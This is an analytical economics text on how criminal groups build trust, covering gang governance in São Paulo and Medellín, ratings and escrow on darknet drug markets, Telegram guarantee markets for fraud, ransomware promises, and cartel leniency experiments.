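São Paulo is the best-known example of peace under a criminal monopoly. The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a prison gang that runs its own justice system, came to dominate the city's poor neighbourhoods, and murders fell sharply during the 2000s. In *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, Biderman, Sergio De Lima and colleagues (2014) estimated the gang's effect by comparing favelas it took over at different times. They found that PCC dominance reduced violent crime but not property crime. A gang that wants to avoid police attention has more reason to prevent murders than thefts.

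The PCC probably did not cause the whole decline, which began before its rise. Most other kinds of crime also fell in São Paulo. A World Economic Forum article (2018) attributes the fall in murders mainly to strict gun controls and changes in policing.

No single gang controls Medellín, Colombia. *Gang rule*, a University of Chicago summary of research on the city, reports that more than 350 small gangs, called combos, occupy almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. They punish thieves, settle quarrels between neighbours, and tax residents and businesses. The research draws on interviews with 118 leaders and members of 41 criminal groups and a survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

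*Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leaders said they governed to protect their drug profits from the police. Residents of an orderly neighbourhood have less reason to call the police, so the gang loses fewer drugs and members. To test this, Blattman and colleagues used changes to the city's internal borders in 1987, which left some blocks closer to state security forces than others for three decades. Gangs closer to the security forces provided more order, mainly where potential drug profits were highest.

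A drug-selling gang in Medellín can therefore profit from its neighbours' goodwill. Salvadoran gangs had less reason to seek it, because they earned most of their money by extorting local businesses.

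## Ratings and escrow on darknet drug markets

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through anonymizing software and use to trade mostly illegal goods for cryptocurrency. A drug dealer in Medellín answers to a gang that knows where to find him, but buyers, sellers and site operators on a darknet market usually don't know who the others are. They can't use violence against a cheat they can't find, so these markets rely on ratings, escrow and rulings by their own staff.

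Silk Road, the first large darknet drug market, opened in 2011 and looked much like a lawful shopping site. Its drug sales totaled about $200 million in 34 months, according to *A reputation for the good stuff*, a thesis from Montana State University. After the authorities closed it in 2013, other markets took its place. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) covers eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023, including the six in the table.

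| Market | Period observed | Sellers | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | November 2011 to August 2013 | 2,336 | $62 million |
| Silk Road 2.0 | November 2013 to October 2014 | 1,202 | $122 million |
| Agora | December 2013 to February 2015 | 1,961 | $41 million |
| Evolution | January 2014 to February 2015 | 2,352 | $44 million |
| AlphaBay | December 2014 to May 2017 | 6,101 | $219 million |
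| Nemesis | March 2022 to January 2023 | 372 | $6 million |

These estimates count customers' reviews as sales, so they leave out unreviewed purchases. The figure for Silk Road is less than a third of the thesis's total, partly because it covers a shorter period.

### One purchase, step by step

As in the simple model of trust, suppose a buyer orders a gram of cocaine for $90 and supplying it costs the seller $60. She can't inspect the cocaine or be sure he has any, but she can see how earlier customers rated him.

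A seller with a ruined rating can open a new account under another name, so a cheat can't lose much more than the value of his account. On AlphaBay he could also lose a $300 deposit, as Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*. Because cheats can start over, buyers have reason to be wary of new accounts. On Abacus, a more recent market, newcomers typically charged lower prices to attract customers, according to Tech4Humanity Lab's *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus*.

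The buyer has to give the seller a postal address to receive the parcel. Encryption can hide the address from everyone else, but the seller can still threaten to publish it if she complains. He gives her no comparable leverage over him. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022) suggest in *Dealing with Uncertainty* that fear of retaliation may be one reason buyers leave so few bad reviews.

If a buyer pays for cocaine in advance, the seller can keep her money and send nothing. With escrow, the market holds the payment until she confirms that the cocaine has arrived. If she does nothing, the market pays the seller automatically after a few weeks.

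Escrow gives the buyer a chance to cheat too. She could receive the cocaine, claim it never arrived and ask for her money back. But customs officers may have seized the parcel, in which case neither side is lying. The market's staff have to settle the dispute without having seen the parcel, so the two parties' past behaviour may be their best evidence.

A buyer may discover that cocaine is weak or contaminated only after using it. She can then warn others in a review or on a discussion forum, but she gains little by doing so. *The Moral Embeddedness of Cryptomarkets* classifies the motives expressed in 2 million reviews from Silk Road, AlphaBay and Hansa. About a third reflected moral norms, meaning concern for others without expecting anything back. These norms were especially important in warnings about dishonest sellers. The rating system that deters dealers from cheating therefore depends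 partly on buyers' goodwill towards strangers.

Ratings work less well on a seller who plans to retire. He has no future sales to protect, so he can accept advance payment for many orders and disappear, which is known as an exit scam. Escrow prevents this, but only if the market's operators don't disappear with the money they hold.

### Trusting the market itself

If a market holds its customers' money, running it has to be worth more to its operators than the money they could steal. Suppose the market charges a 5% commission and holds each payment for two weeks. It then holds two weeks' worth of sales at any time, equal to 40 weeks of commission. Ignoring running costs, operators who expect the site to survive for less than 40 more weeks would make more money by taking the deposits and leaving.

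This calculation depends on how long the operators expect to stay in business, and Eschenbaum and Liebert note that most darknet markets are short-lived. The size of the market makes no difference, because deposits and commissions grow together. Holding payments for longer protects buyers better against dishonest sellers but makes theft by the operators more tempting.

In mid-March 2015, users of Evolution could no longer withdraw their bitcoin. Evolution was then the largest darknet market and had a reputation for stability and professionalism. The operators blamed technical difficulties and also froze the money in escrow. Users began to realize what was happening after two or three days, and within a week the site was gone. The operators had taken about 130,000 bitcoin, then worth roughly $34 million.

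The $34 million is about three-quarters of the sales that Cuevas and Christin attribute to Evolution over 13 months. Either their estimate is far too low or users had left a lot of money in their accounts, which the operators controlled as fully as the escrow. Even if true sales were five times the estimate, the operators would have needed more than three years to earn $34 million from a 5% commission.

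Even with this risk, escrow can be better for a buyer, since she has to judge one market instead of thousands of sellers. But it adds a danger for sellers, who would otherwise be paid before mailing anything. Andrei and colleagues point out that police can also seize money in escrow, and that it can lose value while the seller waits because cryptocurrency prices swing widely.

### What sellers lost with their ratings

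A bachelor's thesis, *The Effect of Feedback-Texts on the Sellers Performance on the Crypto Market*, repeated the analysis by Przepiorka and colleagues on data from Silk Road and also found that better-rated sellers charged more and sold faster. Hardy and Norgaard (2016), in *Reputation in the Internet Black Market*, used cannabis listings from November 2013 to October 2014, dates that match Silk Road 2.0, and concluded that reputation was enough to keep trade going without outside enforcement. Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, reported that established sellers with high ratings on Agora charged 20% more than established sellers with low ratings.

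Comparisons like these can overstate or understate the value of a good rating. A seller with good ratings may charge more partly because his drugs are purer, so the price reflects both. Customers who pay high prices may also expect more and give harsher reviews, which would hide some of the rating's value. There is also little variation in ratings to study. The average rating of an established seller on Agora was only two or three points higher, out of 100, than a newcomer's, because most customers gave top marks and poorly rated sellers tended to leave.

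Evolution's disappearance let Eschenbaum and Liebert avoid these problems. About 10% of its sellers moved to Agora, where they had to open new accounts and start without a rating. Sellers publish encryption keys so that customers can message them, and the two economists used these keys to match sellers across the two sites. They could then see how a seller's prices changed when he lost his rating but kept his suppliers and skills. They compared his prices for the same drug in the same quantity, and used other sellers' prices to account for market-wide changes.

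Before the move, the most common ratings among these sellers were 99.5 and above. In the following month, the most common ratings were between 93 and 93.5, low enough to fall in the bottom 15% of sellers. Their prices fell by up to 9% and recovered after 12 to 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller needs to build up a high rating. On average, a seller lost about $4,800 in revenue.

Eschenbaum and Liebert also estimated that a 1% higher rating raised a seller's price by 1%. By that estimate, a fall in rating from 99.5 to 93 should cut prices by between 6% and 7%, reasonably close to the largest price fall they found. When they simply compared ratings and prices, they found little or no effect. This suggests that some studies miss the value of a good rating because of how they measure it.

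The timing fits less well. Ratings dropped at once, but the fall in prices was greatest seven to nine weeks after the move, when ratings were already recovering. Sellers may have tried to keep their old prices until they found that customers wouldn't pay them. Or they may have cut prices for some other reason connected with entering a new market, although their rate of sales did not jump as it might have if they had been trying to win customers quickly.

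The sellers who moved to Agora were also better than average to begin with, and they had more to lose than a typical seller. The result can't show what happened to the roughly 90% who didn't move.

### Weak and missing effects

Other studies found that ratings made little difference. *Reputation in AlphaBay* (Van Waardenberg, 2021) looked at 1,655 drug listings from 555 AlphaBay sellers. Customer feedback did not substantially affect a seller's success, but forum discussions did.

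Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, examined 10,465 purchases from 82 sellers on Silk Road 3.1, another successor to the original site. Ratings had no overall effect on prices, but for drugs other than prescription medicines, a rating ten points higher went with a price about 7% higher. A likely reason is that buyers can compare a branded pill with pictures of the real thing but can't tell what is in a bag of powder. Ratings were not consistently worth more for drugs with heavier legal penalties, which makes sense because buyers can learn more from a rating about what is in the parcel than about whether the police will intercept it.

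Holtkamp and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of research on online markets. It found that reputation helped sellers overall, but in about 41% of the studies good ratings had no effect on prices or lowered them. In some other research they review, ratings mattered most in a customer's first purchase from a seller, and stopped mattering once the two had dealt with each other.

The largest premiums appear in a master's thesis by Taylor (2026), *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox*, which covers 43,208 AlphaBay listings. Sellers with perfect ratings charged more in 15 of 16 product categories, all except body modification drugs. Taylor gives the premium as 17–52% for the other drugs and 86% for fraud products such as stolen accounts and card details. These figures are too low because Taylor reports differences in the logarithm of the price as percentages. The correct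 premiums are about 18–67% for the same drugs and 135% for fraud products.

Such large differences probably reflect more than ratings. Fraud products vary widely in value, and details of a card with a high credit limit are worth more than those of an empty account, whoever sells them. Taylor also couldn't tell which listings belonged to the same seller, so one expensive seller with many listings could have strongly influenced the result. Favourable written reviews went with higher prices in only eight of the 16 categories.

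Ratings have a clearer effect on how long sellers stay in business. In seven of the eight markets that Cuevas and Christin studied, sellers with an average rating one point higher were 33–64% less likely to disappear at any given time. Sellers who made a lot of money soon after joining a market usually ended up among the richest, and these early earnings were a better guide than ratings to who would earn the most. Ratings seem to do more to drive out bad sellers than to raise good sellers' earnings, which may be why studies that look only at prices disagree so much.

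The evidence on forums is mixed too. Sellers on the Hansa market who received positive mentions on Reddit were about 30% less likely to disappear, while negative mentions had no clear effect. Cuevas and Christin note that other users often disputed the complaints, and that any discussion of a seller may have served as advertising.

All of these studies compare sellers already trading on markets with ratings. They can show whether a good rating gives one seller an advantage over another, but not how much trade there would be if nobody had ratings. The strongest evidence that the system of ratings and escrow works is that thousands of anonymous strangers paid each other tens of millions of dollars a year without a court to turn to.

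### When escrow increases sales

Drug listings on AlphaBay that offered escrow sold less than comparable listings without it, even though buyers should prefer escrow if it makes them safer. Andrei and colleagues studied 466,714 purchases from 30,459 listings, about 80% of which used escrow. They compared listings that the same seller had posted in the same month, accounting for the type of drug, the quantity and the price. The listings with escrow made 5.4 fewer sales each, while the average listing made about 15.

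Escrow increased sales only in deals worth more than about $1,100. The delivery condition from the simple model helps to explain why, because it implies that a good rating protects a small order much better than a large one. A seller who cheats and has to start again with a new account might lose $4,800, as sellers from Evolution did when they moved to Agora. Keeping goods worth $60 to him would then lose him money on average if the chance of losing his reputation were above 1.25%. For goods worth $1,100, that chance would have to be above 23%, and one angry customer among hundreds of satisfied ones may not raise it that far.

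That still doesn't explain why escrow would reduce sales of small orders. Andrei and colleagues found little sign that sellers charged more for it. They suggest that escrow crowds out trust, noting that reviews were warmer and mentioned trust slightly more often when the buyer had paid in advance. But regular customers may have been more likely to use the listings without escrow. They estimate that repeat purchases made up 15% to 34% of the trade. A seller might also reserve advance payment for his most popular products.

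The study also can't show that AlphaBay would have sold more drugs without escrow. A nervous customer may use escrow for her first few orders and pay in advance once she knows the seller. The later sales would then count in favour of advance payment, even though escrow had made the relationship possible.

### Taking a reputation elsewhere

Darknet markets close often, and a seller who can't take his reputation with him has to rebuild it each time. Of the 2,344 sellers whom Eschenbaum and Liebert identified on Agora and Evolution, about 73% had only one account, so when Evolution vanished, most of its sellers had no rating on Agora.

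A seller can still prove who he is by using the same encryption key in both places. If buyers had checked these keys and given full credit for past sales, losing the displayed rating should not have affected prices. The temporary fall in prices suggests that at least some buyers did not do both, and that reputation carried over only in part.

Some markets made it easier for sellers to move by importing their reviews from other markets. Cuevas and Christin included these imported reviews in their analysis and found that sellers with good feedback still tended to have longer careers. In five markets, sellers who had also traded elsewhere were 32–41% less likely to disappear at any given time, but Pandora and Nemesis showed no clear difference. Sellers who work in several markets may also be better organized, so reputation may not explain the whole difference.

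A new market can attract experienced sellers by importing their reviews, so that they don't have to rebuild their reputations. Portable reviews also make it easier for those sellers to leave if another market offers better terms. Across the drug trade, they reduce the damage to users' trust when a market is lost.

### Outsiders to a consensual sale

Outsiders to a cocaine sale include the buyer's family, anyone she steals from to pay for the next gram, and people who live along the smuggling route. If she resells the cocaine, her customers are also outsiders to the original purchase. They agree to buy from her, but they have no say in where she gets her supply and may never see its ratings.

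Resale probably makes up a large share of sales by value, if not by number of orders. High-value deals brought in $108 million on AlphaBay, or 44% of its revenue, according to Andrei and colleagues.

Some outsiders may be better off when drug sales move online. Street dealers can fight over territory and rob each other, but online sellers have no territory to defend and never meet their customers. *Dark net drug markets* argues that physical strength matters little online, where sellers succeed through customer service and knowledge. This account of sellers' incentives is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much violence the markets prevent.

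Any such benefit is also limited to the last part of the supply chain. On Agora and Evolution, the average price of a gram of cocaine ranged from $81 in the United States to $283 in Australia. Eschenbaum and Liebert think the gap probably reflects how hard it is to smuggle cocaine into each country. Somebody still had to bring the drug across the border before a darknet seller could mail it, and website ratings would do nothing to prevent violence among smugglers.

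Defenders of darknet markets also argue that ratings make drugs safer by helping buyers avoid dangerous sellers. A buyer who orders heroin and receives fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, hasn't agreed to that deal, and ratings that prevent such fraud protect her. Cuevas and Christin consider the argument reasonable because poorly rated sellers tend to leave sooner. They treat a long career as a sign that a seller's products are acceptable, but they did not test any drugs.

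Ratings measure customers' satisfaction, not safety. Customers can notice weak cocaine more easily than a contaminant that harms them slowly, and a customer who dies can't leave a review. A single bad review also barely changes the average of a seller with many reviews. One large seller on Nemesis had an average of 4.99 stars from 742 reviews. If a customer poisoned by a batch gave it one star, the average would fall only to 4.98, although the written warning might still deter other buyers.

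The effect on total drug use is harder still to establish. The number of drug users worldwide rose by 26% between 2010 and 2022, according to United Nations figures cited by Holtkamp and colleagues. Among surveyed drug users, the share who had bought drugs online grew from 4% to 15% between 2015 and 2020. Online markets let more people buy a wider range of drugs, so they may have contributed to the increase in users. But drug use could have grown without them, and many of their customers could have switched from street dealers without buying more.

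Whether online sales leave outsiders worse off depends on how harmful each sale is and how many are additional, meaning they would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a street sale does $50 of harm to outsiders and an online sale does $40. An online sale that replaces a street sale reduces harm by $10, while an additional sale adds $40. Outsiders are worse off overall if more than 20% of online sales are additional. In general, the break-even share is the percentage by which moving a sale online reduces its harm. If online sales are at least as harmful as street sales, any additional sale leaves outsiders worse off.

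Records of online sales can't supply either of these figures, because they don't show what buyers would have done without the market or what happened to other people afterwards. Darknet markets are therefore good evidence that ratings and escrow help strangers make illegal deals, but much weaker evidence that those deals leave outsiders worse off overall.

The case for serious harm is strongest for fentanyl, the main cause of the steep rise in overdose deaths in North America. In *A detailed study of a prominent dark web fentanyl trafficking organization*, Caulkins, Schicker and colleagues analysed the sales of one operation on AlphaBay. The operation sold 872,659 items in 5,589 transactions for a little over $2.8 million. These totals don't show how many people died, or how many customers would otherwise have found another supplier. But the average order was about 156 items and cost roughly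 $500, so much of the supply probably went to dealers who resold it to people who had never seen the seller's reviews.

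## Guarantee markets for fraud and hacking services

Guarantee markets, which mostly operate through the messaging app Telegram, hold deposits and escrow for vendors, many of whom sell to fraudsters. These buyers use goods such as lists of stolen phone numbers and fake investment websites to rob other people, whereas someone who buys cocaine online may harm only herself.

A scam gang needs targets, a way to reach them, and a way to collect and hide their money. Tom Robinson, cofounder of the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic, explains in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026) that guarantee markets supply all three. Vendors sell stolen personal data, SIM cards, fake websites and access to other people's bank accounts. Some sell tasers and electrified shackles of the kind that scam compounds in Southeast Asia use on trafficked workers. Robinson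 cites an estimate that the compounds hold 300,000 of these workers.

Neither these workers nor the people they are forced to defraud agreed to the vendors' deals, so both groups are outsiders. Fraud also fits the definition of harmful cooperation more easily than drug dealing does. Suppose a victim sends $100,000 to a fake investment site. The gang, the launderer and the seller of the website divide her money, so together they can't gain more than she loses. If they spend $10,000 of it on rent and equipment, they gain $90,000 while she loses $100,000, so the fraud does net harm even without counting her distress or the workers' captivity.

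Some of the trade may be harmless. In *The Tudou Succession*, a report for the security company Flare, d'Eon (2026) found vendors of graphic design, cigarettes and visa services alongside the launderers and data thieves. Telegram once defended guarantee markets as a way for Chinese users to move money past capital controls. Robinson replied that the largest ones exist almost entirely to serve scams. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Telegram hosted the markets and Elliptic makes money by tracing illicit funds. Counting listings wouldn't settle the question, because one launderer can handle more money than hundreds of cigarette sellers.

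### Deposits, escrow and arbitration

A new vendor pays the market a deposit in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether keeps at about one dollar. He then opens a public Telegram group under the market's brand and advertises. Buyers pay through escrow, as on darknet drug markets. If the market's staff rule against the vendor in a dispute, they can also use his deposit to compensate the buyer.

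The deposit matters most when a vendor handles his customer's money. Escrow protects someone buying a website, because the vendor isn't paid until it works. But a launderer holds the gang's money while he moves it, and withholding his fee would not stop him from keeping that money. If he could steal $100,000, losing a $1,000 deposit would hardly deter him. With $200,000 on deposit, he does better to pass the money on if he thinks that stealing it carries more than a 50% chance of losing the deposit.

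Real deposits vary about as widely. Most vendors deposit between a few hundred and a thousand dollars, according to Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026). Tajin Group, which steals payment-card details and launders money, advertised a deposit of 208,848 USDT on its Telegram profile.

Guarantee markets also usually forbid vendors from working on more than one market at a time. Tajin stopped trading on a market called Dabai in April 2026 before it started on Xinbi around May. The rule makes expulsion a harsher punishment, because a vendor who cheats has no second market to sell on. It may also limit competition between markets. Recorded Future thinks the markets' operators probably have a common understanding, which would resemble the New York refuse carters' agreement to leave each other's customers alone. But one vendor's move is weak evidence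 of such an agreement, and the operators compete hard for vendors when a rival closes.

### From Huione to Xinbi

Huione Guarantee opened in 2021 as part of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and became the largest illicit online market on record. The RUSI commentary puts its transactions at $31 billion or more, compared with $216 million for Silk Road.

In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau named Huione Group a major money-laundering concern, and Telegram removed both Huione and its rival Xinbi Guarantee. D'Eon reports that within weeks, more than 30 markets were competing for the displaced vendors. Many vendors went to Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione already owned 30%, and activity there rose about seventyfold. Xinbi opened new Telegram channels within days, and its daily traffic nearly doubled.

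Tudou closed in January 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Three smaller markets then announced that they had bought its assets. Each claimed at least 1,800 of Tudou's vendor groups, although they can't all have acquired the same ones. One, Tiancheng, did take over Tudou's main channels, which had more than 570,000 members. It offered Tudou's former vendors three months without service fees, but much of the trade went to Xinbi instead.

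Britain sanctioned Xinbi on 26 March 2026. The foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (FCDO, 2026) lists the company under human rights rules that freeze its assets and disqualify it from acting as a company director. The United States followed on 9 September. *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (U.S. Treasury, 2026) reports that Xinbi had processed more than $24 billion since about 2022. The Treasury also sanctioned the makers of an encrypted messaging app and a payment app that Xinbi had promoted to its users since mid-2025, when police attention was growing.

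On the same day, the authorities announced the seizure of $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. Reddick (2026) reported in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* that two of these wallets, holding $12 million, had collected payments from vendors. A court had authorized the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and its main channel went offline. More than 4,600 vendors had been trading there the week before.

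| Market | Closed or disrupted | Lower estimate of transactions | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione | May 2025 | $27 billion (d’Eon) | $31 billion (RUSI) |
| Tudou | January 2026 | $12 billion (d’Eon) | $14.6 billion (RUSI) |
| Xinbi | September 2026 | $24 billion (U.S. Treasury) | $36 billion (TRM Labs, a blockchain-analysis firm) |

Xinbi's administrators told users that they would switch from USDT to USDD, a similar currency that is harder for the authorities to seize. Robinson told Reddick that the administrators would probably try to rebuild but would find it very hard under sanctions. Xinbi's vendors could move to Tiancheng or several similar markets that were still open that summer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force* page, updated on 24 November, lists $1.08 billion restrained across all the strike force's cases, not just Xinbi.

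Vendors left Huione quickly, which suggests that they could easily replace any one market. But many moved to another guarantor instead of trading without one, so they probably needed the guarantee.

### Guarantors on a hacking forum

Hackers on exploit.in, a major Russian-language forum, rely on similar arrangements. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) studied how members trade crypters, which disguise malicious software so that antivirus programs don't recognize it. From about a million posts, they picked out 491 threads dated January 2020 to August 2025. Listed prices included $5 to disguise one file and $8,000 to $12,000 a month for a disguise not shared with other customers. The main buyers were people running malware campaigns, who often needed a new disguise within hours of antivirus companies detecting the old one.

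A buyer can check a disguised file with a virus scanner, but she can't tell how long the disguise will last. Some sellers therefore promise it will work for three to seven days and offer to redo it free if it fails sooner. She still has to trust that promise, so forum members expect her to pay through a guarantor, who holds the money and settles disputes. Moderators close the threads of suspect sellers and make them pay a deposit, usually between $500 and $1,800, before they can advertise again.

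Jeannot and colleagues argue that these safeguards let a programmer sell crypters to criminals he has never met, so that each can specialize. The malware then infects the computers of outsiders. The argument fits the discussions the researchers read, but they couldn't verify how many sales took place or what the buyers did with the crypters.

They also compared exploit.in with HackForums, an English-language forum that relies more on free trials and members' recommendations. The products on HackForums were simpler. Guarantors may have helped exploit.in support trade in more advanced products, but exploit.in also charges $200 to join and seems to attract more professional criminals in the first place.

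### Trust signals on Telegram

Most criminal channels on Telegram have much weaker safeguards than a guarantee market. Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Where is Dmitry going?*, collected about 1.1 million messages from 543 groups and channels, mostly Russian-speaking. They looked for 28 features of hacking forums that deter sellers from cheating or help buyers judge them. Only a small fraction of these features, including escrow, reviews and scammer warnings, existed on Telegram, and users rarely mentioned them. The researchers suggested that a newcomer who found such channels by following links could expect low-value trade at most, such as stolen data.

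Sellers can also earn a reputation on a forum and use it to do business on Telegram. The same researchers sampled 500 forum advertisements that linked to Telegram and found that sellers mainly used it to talk privately with customers. Others used it to deliver services automatically or to display evidence of past work.

By 2024 Huione had been operating on Telegram for three years, so the finding describes the channels in the sample, not Telegram as a whole. Trade was low-value in channels with weak safeguards and reached billions of dollars in markets with deposits, as the theory of trust would predict. But the two groups also differ in language, customers and products, which could explain part of the contrast.

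More recent data suggest that the most active advertisers try harder to seem reliable. For *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric used software to identify advertisements for servers, mass-mailing systems and other equipment in 167 criminal communities on Telegram. Claims to be "bulletproof", meaning able to withstand complaints and police action, rose from 1.2% among the least active quarter of advertisers to 26.2% among the most active. Promises of support, warranties or proof of delivery rose from 1.4% to 21.5%. Anyone can make such claims, however, and a busy advertiser may not sell much.

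### Can markets full of cheats trade anything valuable?

Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio doubted that criminals could trade reliably in the public chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers and bank logins. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2010), they argued that a buyer couldn't tell a real login from a fake one, and a seller who took the money and sent nothing faced no penalty. Honest traders therefore lost part of their income to cheats. Those who could form reliable partnerships would leave the channels to cheats and beginners.

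The title refers to the low prices. If a login gives access to $2,000, a thief has little reason to sell it for $10 unless it is fake or he can't get the money out. Herley and Florêncio concluded that estimates of the underground economy's size were far too high because they were based on the assumption that what people advertised was real and would sell at face value.

Cheating is common in these markets. Experienced members of exploit.in think that most crypter sellers are frauds or do substandard work, even with guarantors available. Tajin has complained about its former suppliers of stolen cards. Advertisements are still a poor measure of trade, since three markets claimed the same Tudou vendors.

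Guarantee markets are evidence against Herley and Florêncio's claim that little of value changes hands in illicit markets. The evidence for the size of guarantee markets comes from recorded cryptocurrency payments, not just offers to sell. Herley and Florêncio's argument also depends on vendors having nothing to lose by cheating, but a vendor who cheats in a guarantee market can lose his deposit. Their reasoning still applies to open channels, where nobody has anything to lose.

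Specialization helps explain the low prices. A stolen bank login may be worth little to a hacker who has no way to withdraw the money safely. It is worth much more to a gang that can hire a launderer, and a guarantee market makes it easier to find one who won't steal the money. Both sides can then gain from a sale at a low price.

### Transactions are not losses

Even accurate totals for these markets don't measure what victims lose. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) gives the $36 billion figure for Xinbi but counts only $17 billion coming in. TRM Labs' earlier report, *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*, found that Xinbi's wallets had received $8.9 billion. Both totals are about twice the money received, probably because they count most payments once when they arrive and again when they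 leave.

The market's transaction total also depends on what people buy. A $500 list of phone numbers may lead to $100,000 in losses, yet it adds only $500 to the total. Laundering that $100,000 could add the full amount without causing the victim any further loss. A Chinese saver who moves his own money abroad through the market also adds to the total without defrauding anybody.

Direct estimates of losses have the opposite problem, because they include scams that didn't involve a guarantee market. US officials say Americans lose nearly $10 billion a year to cryptocurrency investment fraud and confidence scams, according to The Block's *US strike force freezes and seizes over $580 million in crypto* (2026). The RUSI commentary cites a worldwide estimate of $442 billion for online scams of all kinds in 2025. To work out how much guarantee markets add to these losses, a researcher would need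 to know how many of the scams would have failed or never started without the markets.

### Promises to ransomware victims

A ransomware attacker encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Unlike most offenders, he needs his victim to trust him. Suppose rebuilding its files would cost a company $400,000, and the ransom is $100,000. Paying makes sense only if the company thinks it has more than a 25% chance of getting a working key. Ransomware groups therefore trade under recognizable names, answer victims' questions and sometimes unlock a few files free as proof.

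Sending the key costs the attacker almost nothing, so even a modest reputation is enough to make keeping his word worthwhile. A victim is better off with an attacker who keeps his word. If the company has a 90% chance of recovering its files, it gains $260,000 on average by paying. But a group that keeps its promises also makes the next victim more likely to pay, which makes further attacks more profitable and harms the outsiders who become its future victims.

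Many groups also copy the files and demand payment for a promise to delete them. This promise is much harder to believe, because the victim can't check whether the attacker kept a copy. Suppose the attacker could sell the copy for $50,000, with a 5% chance that anyone would trace the leak to him. Exposure would have to cost him at least $1 million before deleting the copy became the better choice. With such a low chance of exposure, even a group with a valuable reputation may do better by breaking its promise.

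In 2024 a group called ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes American medical claims. Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom. ALPHV provided the software and collected the payments, while partners known as affiliates carried out the attacks for a share. The affiliate in this case complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept the whole ransom, and said he still had the stolen data. ALPHV shut down, so its leaders no longer had a reputation to protect. Within weeks another group, RansomHub, demanded money for the same data.

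## Attempts to destroy trust among offenders

If ratings and shared secrets make harmful deals possible, offenders should make fewer such deals when somebody undermines them. Competition authorities, prosecutors and police have all tried this. Because an attack on a whole market affects everyone who trades there, it can show whether the market's total trade depends on trust, which a comparison of well-rated and badly rated sellers can't. But most police operations also frighten or arrest people, so a fall in trade may have little to do with trust. And if trade doesn't fall, offenders may have found another way to trust each other.

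### The race to report a cartel

A leniency programme reduces or cancels the penalty of an offender who reports his accomplices. Usually only the first to report gets the full benefit, so a cartel member who doubts his partners has a reason to report before they do. He also knows that they may have the same doubts about him.

In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2011), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues tested leniency programmes on 256 students in Rome, who played in pairs as rival sellers. In each round, the two students could discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, but their agreements weren't binding. Each then picked a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, the price that maximised their joint earnings, each earned 180. But a student who secretly charged 7 while the other charged 9 earned 296 and left the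 partner with 20.

A student could report the cartel either secretly before the partner saw the price or openly afterwards. If neither student reported it, the computer might still detect it at random. Without leniency, a student who reported paid the same fine as the partner. With leniency, a student who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported, each paid half the fine. After each round, the pair had an 85% chance of playing another round together. Otherwise, the students changed partners.

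Leniency increases the amount of trust that a cartel needs. Suppose the fine is 1,000 points, the computer never detects anyone, and a pair returns to the competitive price for good once either student cheats. With leniency, a cheat also reports the cartel, so that the partner can't do it first. One student's expected points over the whole match are then:

| What the two students do | Without leniency | With leniency |
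|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the agreement | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The student cheats, the partner doesn't | 863 | 863 |
| The partner cheats, the student doesn't | 587 | −413 |
| Both cheat | 738 | 238 |

If the partner is loyal, the student gains 337 by being loyal too. If the partner cheats, loyalty costs the student 151 without leniency but 651 with it. Let *β* be the probability that the partner keeps to the agreement. Loyalty is the better choice without leniency if

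337*β* ≥ 151(1 − *β*),

and with leniency if

337*β* ≥ 651(1 − *β*).

The student therefore has to be at least 31% sure of the partner in the first case and 66% sure in the second.

The students' behavior was largely consistent with this reasoning. The next table gives the share of occasions on which a student without a cartel tried to form one, calculated from the differences reported by Bigoni and colleagues.

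| Fine | Chance of random detection | Without leniency | With leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 77% | not tested |
| 1,000 | 0 | 54% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 25% |
| 200 | 10% | 59% | 34% |

In the second row, the chance of detection was zero, so the students only had to fear being reported by each other. Leniency still cut attempts to collude from 54% to 28%, although a standard theory of punishment would predict that a fine has no effect when there is no chance of detection. The fear was justified, because in all 20 cases where a student undercut the agreed price under these rules, the same student also reported the cartel. The drop from 77% to 54% without leniency probably has another cause. Only the students who faced fines had read that cartels were illegal, and that alone may have put some of them off.

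Reporting could also hold a cartel together. With the low fine and no leniency, 59% tried to collude when they could report each other, but only 32% did when they couldn't. At that fine, students whose partners had cheated reported the cartel about 20% of the time, even though they had to pay the fine too. The threat of revenge seems to have reassured people who were thinking of colluding.

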